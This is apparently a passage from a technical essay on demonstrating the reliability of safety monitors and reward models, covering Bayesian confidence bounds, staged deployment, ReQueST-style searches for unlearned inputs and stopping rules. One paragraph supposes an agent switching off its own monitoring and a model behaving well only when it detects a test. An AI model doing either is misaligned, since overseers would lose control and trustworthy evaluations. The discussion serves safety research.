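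These beliefs also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how long the clean record is. The worst prior puts the good cars exactly at the goal, so it gives no reason to think any car does better.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

The formula assumes that trials are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who doubts this assumption, and find that failure-free operation can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence.

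Suppose the goal is at most one miss in 10,000, and the worst prior puts a good monitor exactly at that rate. If its misses are independent, it has only a 0.7% chance of catching 50,000 hazards in a row. A bad monitor that has seen only easy conditions, such as a warehouse with only adult staff, could keep a clean record for much longer. So as the clean record grows, the odds shift from a good monitor towards a bad one that has seen only easy conditions. In a calculation of this kind by Salako and Muhammad, confidence first rises and then falls towards zero.

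This is partly because the extreme prior gives no weight to monitors that are much better than the goal. An assessor with evidence that a monitor is that good could add this as another belief. The concern is still reasonable, because a record of 50,000 hazards from one site in one season is weaker evidence than you might expect from its size. The engineers should check how often conditions changed while they collected it.

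### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

Nobody can collect 30,000 hazards before deployment if hazards occur mainly afterward. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that developers of self-driving cars may be unable to prove that the first vehicle is safe enough for mass production. They propose deploying when expected safety is acceptable, though still uncertain, and using feedback from operation to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

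Staged deployment limits the harm if the expectation is wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022). It uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period. Developers keep exposure small at first and expand it as the failure-free record grows.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the monitor misses so rarely that they can treat the rate as zero, and have no idea how bad it is otherwise. If it has caught every hazard so far, the worst prior gives these chances that it will also catch every hazard in the next stage:

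| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of no misses |
|---|---|
| Any length, with no record yet | 90% |
| A tenth as many hazards as it has caught so far | 99.6% |
| As many again | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |

A very bad monitor would probably have missed a hazard already, and a slightly bad one is unlikely to miss any in a short next stage. The engineers could start with a few robots, each accompanied by a person who can stop it, and then repeatedly double the total number of hazards the monitor has faced. Each doubling would have at most a 2.6% chance of a miss. Expanding tenfold at once would restore most of the original risk.

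The people near the first robots still face more risk than those who meet later ones, which is a reason to supervise the early stages closely. The calculation also assumes that later stages resemble earlier ones. Moving from city streets to freeways breaks that assumption, and retraining the robot's steering software can break it too, by lowering the monitor's detection rate.

### Carrying evidence to a new context

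Assessors often either reuse all the evidence from an old setting or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a middle course. In their example, a self-driving car stays in the same city with the same software, but winter gives way to summer. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

- In each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
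- There is a 90% chance that it fails no more often in summer than in winter.

The reported confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 is 0.844 after 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which it levels off. The paper estimates that the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

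Confidence levels off because winter driving can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter. Only summer driving or a better comparison of the seasons can remove it. This leveling off is more dependable than the exact figures. The paper omits its proof, and the formula for a single context gives a starting point of 0.827, not 0.844.

The 90% is also a judgement, based on adverse scenarios making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. But the car might handle rain well and low evening sun badly, in which case fewer adverse scenarios wouldn't mean fewer failures. A company moving from streets to freeways would find it hard to claim that the new setting was no worse, so it could carry over little of its record. The method also doesn't yet cover changes to the car's own software.

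### Misses and false alarms in the same count

Operational logs often record that a monitor was wrong without recording whether the error was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad studied how this affects conservative Bayesian claims about a monitor's total error rate, which includes both. They found that the missing detail makes no difference if there have been no errors, but can make a very large difference after a single error.

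In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion classifications. The monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion. If the assessor doesn't distinguish between types of error, about 10 billion more error-free classifications are enough to restore 95% confidence. If the assessor knows the type, the worst case requires about 10 trillion. And if nothing rules out a good monitor that never makes this type of error, no amount of further error-free operation is enough.

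Suppose almost all of a good monitor's errors would be false alarms. A miss would then be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good, but we couldn't identify the miss from a log that records errors without their type. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms, then using the lowest result.

Their error rates are far lower than the warehouse camera could plausibly achieve. The gap is also a worst case, so a typical assessor wouldn't lose a factor of a thousand. Recording the type of each error is still worthwhile, because a low total error rate can hide a high miss rate when hazards are rare.

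### Random operation or chosen scenarios

Hazards are rare in random operation, so developers of self-driving cars often test chosen scenarios instead, mostly in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with accumulating miles and found that neither is always better at making a car safer.

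This invented example applies their model to the warehouse. The engineers can run 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from operation or divided equally among 100 types of scenario. The monitor has two faults, each confined to one type of scenario, and the engineers fix any fault they find.

| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operation in that type | 0.01% | 20% |
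| Failures within that type | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures in operation | 1 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |
| Chance that random tests miss the fault | 90% | 14% |
| Chance that scenario tests miss the fault | 0.003% | 90% |

Scenario tests almost always find the first fault, because they give the rare type 100 tests, while random tests would give it about one. Random tests usually find the second fault, which causes 20 times as many failures. After the fixes, the expected failure rate is about 4 in 100,000 with random tests and 18 in 100,000 with scenario tests. But if a failure in the rare type could kill someone and a failure in the common type could only scratch a shelf, the engineers should prefer the scenario tests.

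To get an overall failure rate from scenario tests, engineers have to weight the results for each scenario type by how often it occurs in operation. If failures come from a heavy tail of rare surprises, many scenario types may be missing from the tests.

Simulation makes it easy to run more scenarios, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. Engineers improve a simulator until its estimate is within 2 percentage points of the real one, then run 50,000 simulated scenarios. Allowing for the possible 2-point error, the real rate lies between 0.7% and 5.0% with 90% confidence. The 500 real scenarios alone give a narrower range, 1.8% to 5.0%, with 95% confidence. The extra runs would help only if the engineers first showed that the simulator's error is much smaller than 2 points,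 which takes more real scenarios.

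## Searching for unlearned inputs and deciding when to stop

Rare hazards appear in a random log only as often as they occur, so developers may wait years to collect enough examples. They can instead search for inputs that the monitor or reward model handles badly, ask people to label them, and add them to the training data. If the search runs in a simulator, it can include hazards such as a person stepping in front of a robot without endangering anyone.

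### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a search algorithm called ReQueST, which trains a reward model before the agent acts in the real environment:

1. Record behaviour in the real environment and train a simulator on it. The simulator is a network that predicts what happens after each action.
2. Use the simulator to generate short imagined behaviours that would be informative to label.
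3. Ask a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and go back to step 2 until the person is satisfied with it.
5. Deploy an agent that uses the simulator and the reward model to plan its actions.

Step 2 has four separate goals. The last column shows what each one produced in a car-racing game.

| The search looks for | Reason | Typical result |
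|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | The reward model may be wrong to like it | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour is rare in ordinary data | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| High uncertainty | A label is likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Novelty | It differs from everything labelled so far | The car stands still |

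Uncertainty here means disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. For each goal, the search looks for the imagined behaviour τ that maximises:

J(τ) + λ · ln p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the behaviour meets the goal, and p(τ) is the behaviour's probability under the simulator. A large λ keeps the search realistic, while a small one allows stranger behaviour that may be more informative but harder for a person to judge.

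Reddy and colleagues also used a simple navigation task, in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted higher rewards for going even further in that direction. The search for high predicted reward produced positions in the far corner, and labelling them "neutral" corrected the mistake before any agent could exploit it.

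In the final test, the agent started in the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the original starting point detected none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than these simpler methods on the navigation task. In the car-racing game, ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same, mostly because the simpler methods' clips were less varied and rarely showed unsafe driving. A program, rather than people, provided all the labels.

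### From a flat map to first-person images

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a first-person view. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the platform as safely as they could, which provided the data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 person-hours labelling simulated clips by drawing reward sketches, curves that show how well the agent is doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 came from searches for high and low predicted reward.

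ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were accidental mistakes by the contractors. ReQueST's agent performed somewhat worse, eating two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The images were only 96 by 72 pixels, and the simulator was tiny by current standards. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check the finished agent inside the simulator but found it too inaccurate.

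### The search can't leave the simulator

A search like this can find only inputs the simulator can produce, and the original tests made that easier by using simulators with broad coverage. In one test, a classifier started with labels for the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and had to recognise 0 to 4. ReQueST could produce images of the missing digits for labelling because Reddy and colleagues had trained the image generator on all ten. A generator trained only on 5 to 9 would probably not have drawn a recognisable 2. In the navigation task, they wrote the rules of movement by hand and let the search place the agent anywhere on the map.

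A simulator doesn't always have to show the accident itself. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall from the simulator's training data, the final agent was about as safe as before, because people could label the approach to the edge as dangerous. This wouldn't work for a hazard with no visible warning signs, as in their example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens.

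Stronger simulators, now usually called world models, can generate some events that are missing from the recordings developers give them. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a world model that generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, even though developers had fine-tuned it only on successful robot demonstrations.

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses a world model to generate new examples of known failures. It takes the robot's movements from a recorded failure, such as dropping a reel of components, and inserts them into the scene of a successful recording. The world model then generates a video of what would happen. In a small test, adding 75 such clips to 66 real recordings raised the number of failures a detector caught from 28 to 33 out of 36, and cut the number of clean recordings with a false alarm from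 five to none out of 41. Because the method needs a recorded failure to start from, it is better at showing a known failure in new surroundings than at discovering an unknown one.

A learned simulator can produce realistic video that misrepresents which states are dangerous. The world model in *When World Models Lie* (2026) was trained on 3,000 scripted runs, including 1,286 failures, yet its ordinary errors still misplaced the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In a search that uses such a simulator, a robot may appear to pass a person safely at a distance where it would actually hit them.

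People can also search for unlearned inputs. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had a person play the racing game inside the simulator for about five minutes, deliberately driving off the road at times. By their measure, the person's clips were nearly twice as varied as ReQueST's. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computation per clip, or about four hours for its safest model. Agents trained on the person's clips scored higher, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

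ReQueST did reach a few regions that the player missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that these are probably rare situations the agent needn't prioritise, but rare situations matter for a safety monitor, which is a good reason to run both searches.

### Is uncertainty a good guide to what to label?

Developers who already have a large pool of unlabelled examples can label the ones on which the model is least certain, instead of generating new ones. This is called active learning, and it works only if the model's uncertainty indicates where it is wrong.

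Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons of text summaries to label. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned each on its own random half of the comparisons. They then repeatedly took 16 comparisons and obtained a label for the one on which the models disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate than a model trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

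To find out why, they treated the answers of another reward model, trained on all the data, as correct, so that they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining, which supports this. Choosing the comparisons on which a single model was least certain didn't help either. Many of those were probably close calls on which people also disagree, and one more label on such a comparison gives the model little information.

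Active selection did much better in some newer results. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a reward model that scores the individual steps of a solution performed better when trained on 256,000 actively chosen examples than on the same number drawn at random from a pool of more than a million. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection with an ensemble of separate networks clearly beat random selection, but active selection with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random neurons, did not.

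*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a chatbot trained conventionally on 200,000. The method used uncertainty to decide which answers to compare, but it also updated the chatbot and the reward model after every batch and changed the training rule to keep performance from collapsing. The tenfold gain therefore can't be credited to uncertainty alone. A larger reward model replaced the human raters and also judged the final chatbot, so the evaluation would have missed any mistake that model made as a rater.

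*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in language models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it made each round of labelling and training about 20 times slower. Active selection did prevent some collapses in general ability in one small model. The method tested chose prompts with unpredictable answers and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It didn't use disagreement between models, so the result is only weak evidence about ensembles.

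How developers build the model may explain some of these differences. *RewardUQ* compared uncertainty methods and found that model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Which uncertainty developers reduce also matters. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) argues that a label helps most when it concerns behaviour that a good policy is likely to use. For a hazard monitor, engineers would probably weight uncertainty by potential harm instead.

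### Forks with six tines

Developers can also decide in advance which kinds of variation to add. Suppose a network has learned to recognise forks from photographs in which they have three, four or five tines. A six-tined fork may have a familiar material, handle, background and lighting, and be new only in the number of tines, but that number may decide whether the network classifies it as a fork. A novelty score that adds up hundreds of features could easily miss the difference.

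The developers need to include forks with two and six tines, and decide whether an object with one tine should count as a fork. More photographs of four-tined forks from new angles wouldn't help much. Varying the backgrounds and lighting is meant to teach the network to ignore them.

The same approach could help align language models. A chatbot may learn to be honest and follow instructions from millions of everyday requests, then work as an agent that could switch off its own monitoring. Deciding whether to do so would be new to the chatbot, even if the text looked like any other programming task. Developers could add training scenarios about evading human control, acquiring power or reconsidering goals, and vary the setting, length and style of each.

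To add useful variation, somebody has to think of the dimension that matters, and with hundreds of possible dimensions the added examples will be thinly spread. Developers can check for this problem, at least partly, by withholding some of the new variation from training. If a network trained on two to five tines also recognises six, it has probably learned more than a list of numbers. A capable model may also recognise artificial scenarios as tests and learn to behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. This is harder to check, because the withheld scenarios may look just as artificial as the others.

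### New labels no longer change the model

ReQueST stops when the person is satisfied that clips with high predicted reward look good, clips with low predicted reward look bad, and clips the model is uncertain about are also hard for a person to judge. A more formal rule is to stop when further labels no longer improve the model's accuracy or change its scores.

This justifies ending the current search, because more labels of the same kind would probably be wasted, but it doesn't show that the model is good enough. In the apple task, performance levelled off after about 250 reward sketches, while the agent was still leaving one apple in three. Rahtz and colleagues attributed many of the remaining mistakes to the simulator, which more sketches couldn't fix. They also found that the reward model's error on held-out sketches poorly predicted the agent's performance, partly because the clips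 didn't represent the situations it met in use.

Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded drives for their simulator until its validation error stopped falling, at about 600 drives. The agent then coped with a new colour for either the road or the grass, but did much worse when both changed. The validation error couldn't have shown this, because the validation drives had the usual colours.

If the search and the model share a blind spot, new labels can stop changing the model before the blind spot is fixed. Suppose neither the simulator nor the warehouse monitor distinguishes a person under a grey blanket from a bare floor. The search will never produce a clip that shows the difference, the ensemble members' predictions will not diverge over it, and the monitor will stabilize while still missing the person.

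The labels can also be wrong in ways that repeating the process won't fix. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers about unsafe clips, their safest method was robust to up to about 10% wrong answers but broke down beyond 15%.

### Independent searches find nothing new

Two teams can search separately and compare the weaknesses they find. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population:

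total ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If team A finds 40 weaknesses, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. If team B had found only weaknesses already on team A's list, the estimate would be 40, with none left to find.

The formula assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that one team's success doesn't affect the other's. Two teams that use the same simulator share its limits. If the monitor has another 50 weaknesses that the simulator can't show, neither list will change, but the true number remaining will be 54. Agreement between the teams is better evidence if one uses a simulator and the other stages scenes with volunteers, although both could still fail to think of the blanket.

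If a search generates clips independently and by a fixed method, and 300 in a row reveal no new weakness, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of further clips from that search would reveal one. Counts of weaknesses found exactly once can give a similar estimate. The 1% applies only to the search's clips and is not a miss rate for the warehouse. A search that keeps adapting to its discoveries doesn't meet these conditions.

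### The budget runs out

Most searches end because the team runs out of money or time. The team can then report what it tried, such as "two weeks of search in this simulator found no further misses", but it cannot draw a conclusion about the monitor without evidence that the search would have found a weakness if one existed.

Engineers can get some of that evidence by planting weaknesses. They could train a copy of the monitor without any images of squatting people, confirm that it misses them, and give it to a search team that doesn't know what they removed. If the team doesn't find the problem within the usual budget, its failure to find problems in the real monitor is only weak evidence that there are none.

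Finding every planted weakness is less conclusive than missing some. If the team finds all ten, and those ten are a random sample of the weaknesses that matter, the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is still 26%. But they won't be a random sample, because engineers can plant only weaknesses they have thought of. For example, a person under a grey blanket could be missing from the simulator, the search and the list of planted weaknesses, and first appear in the warehouse.
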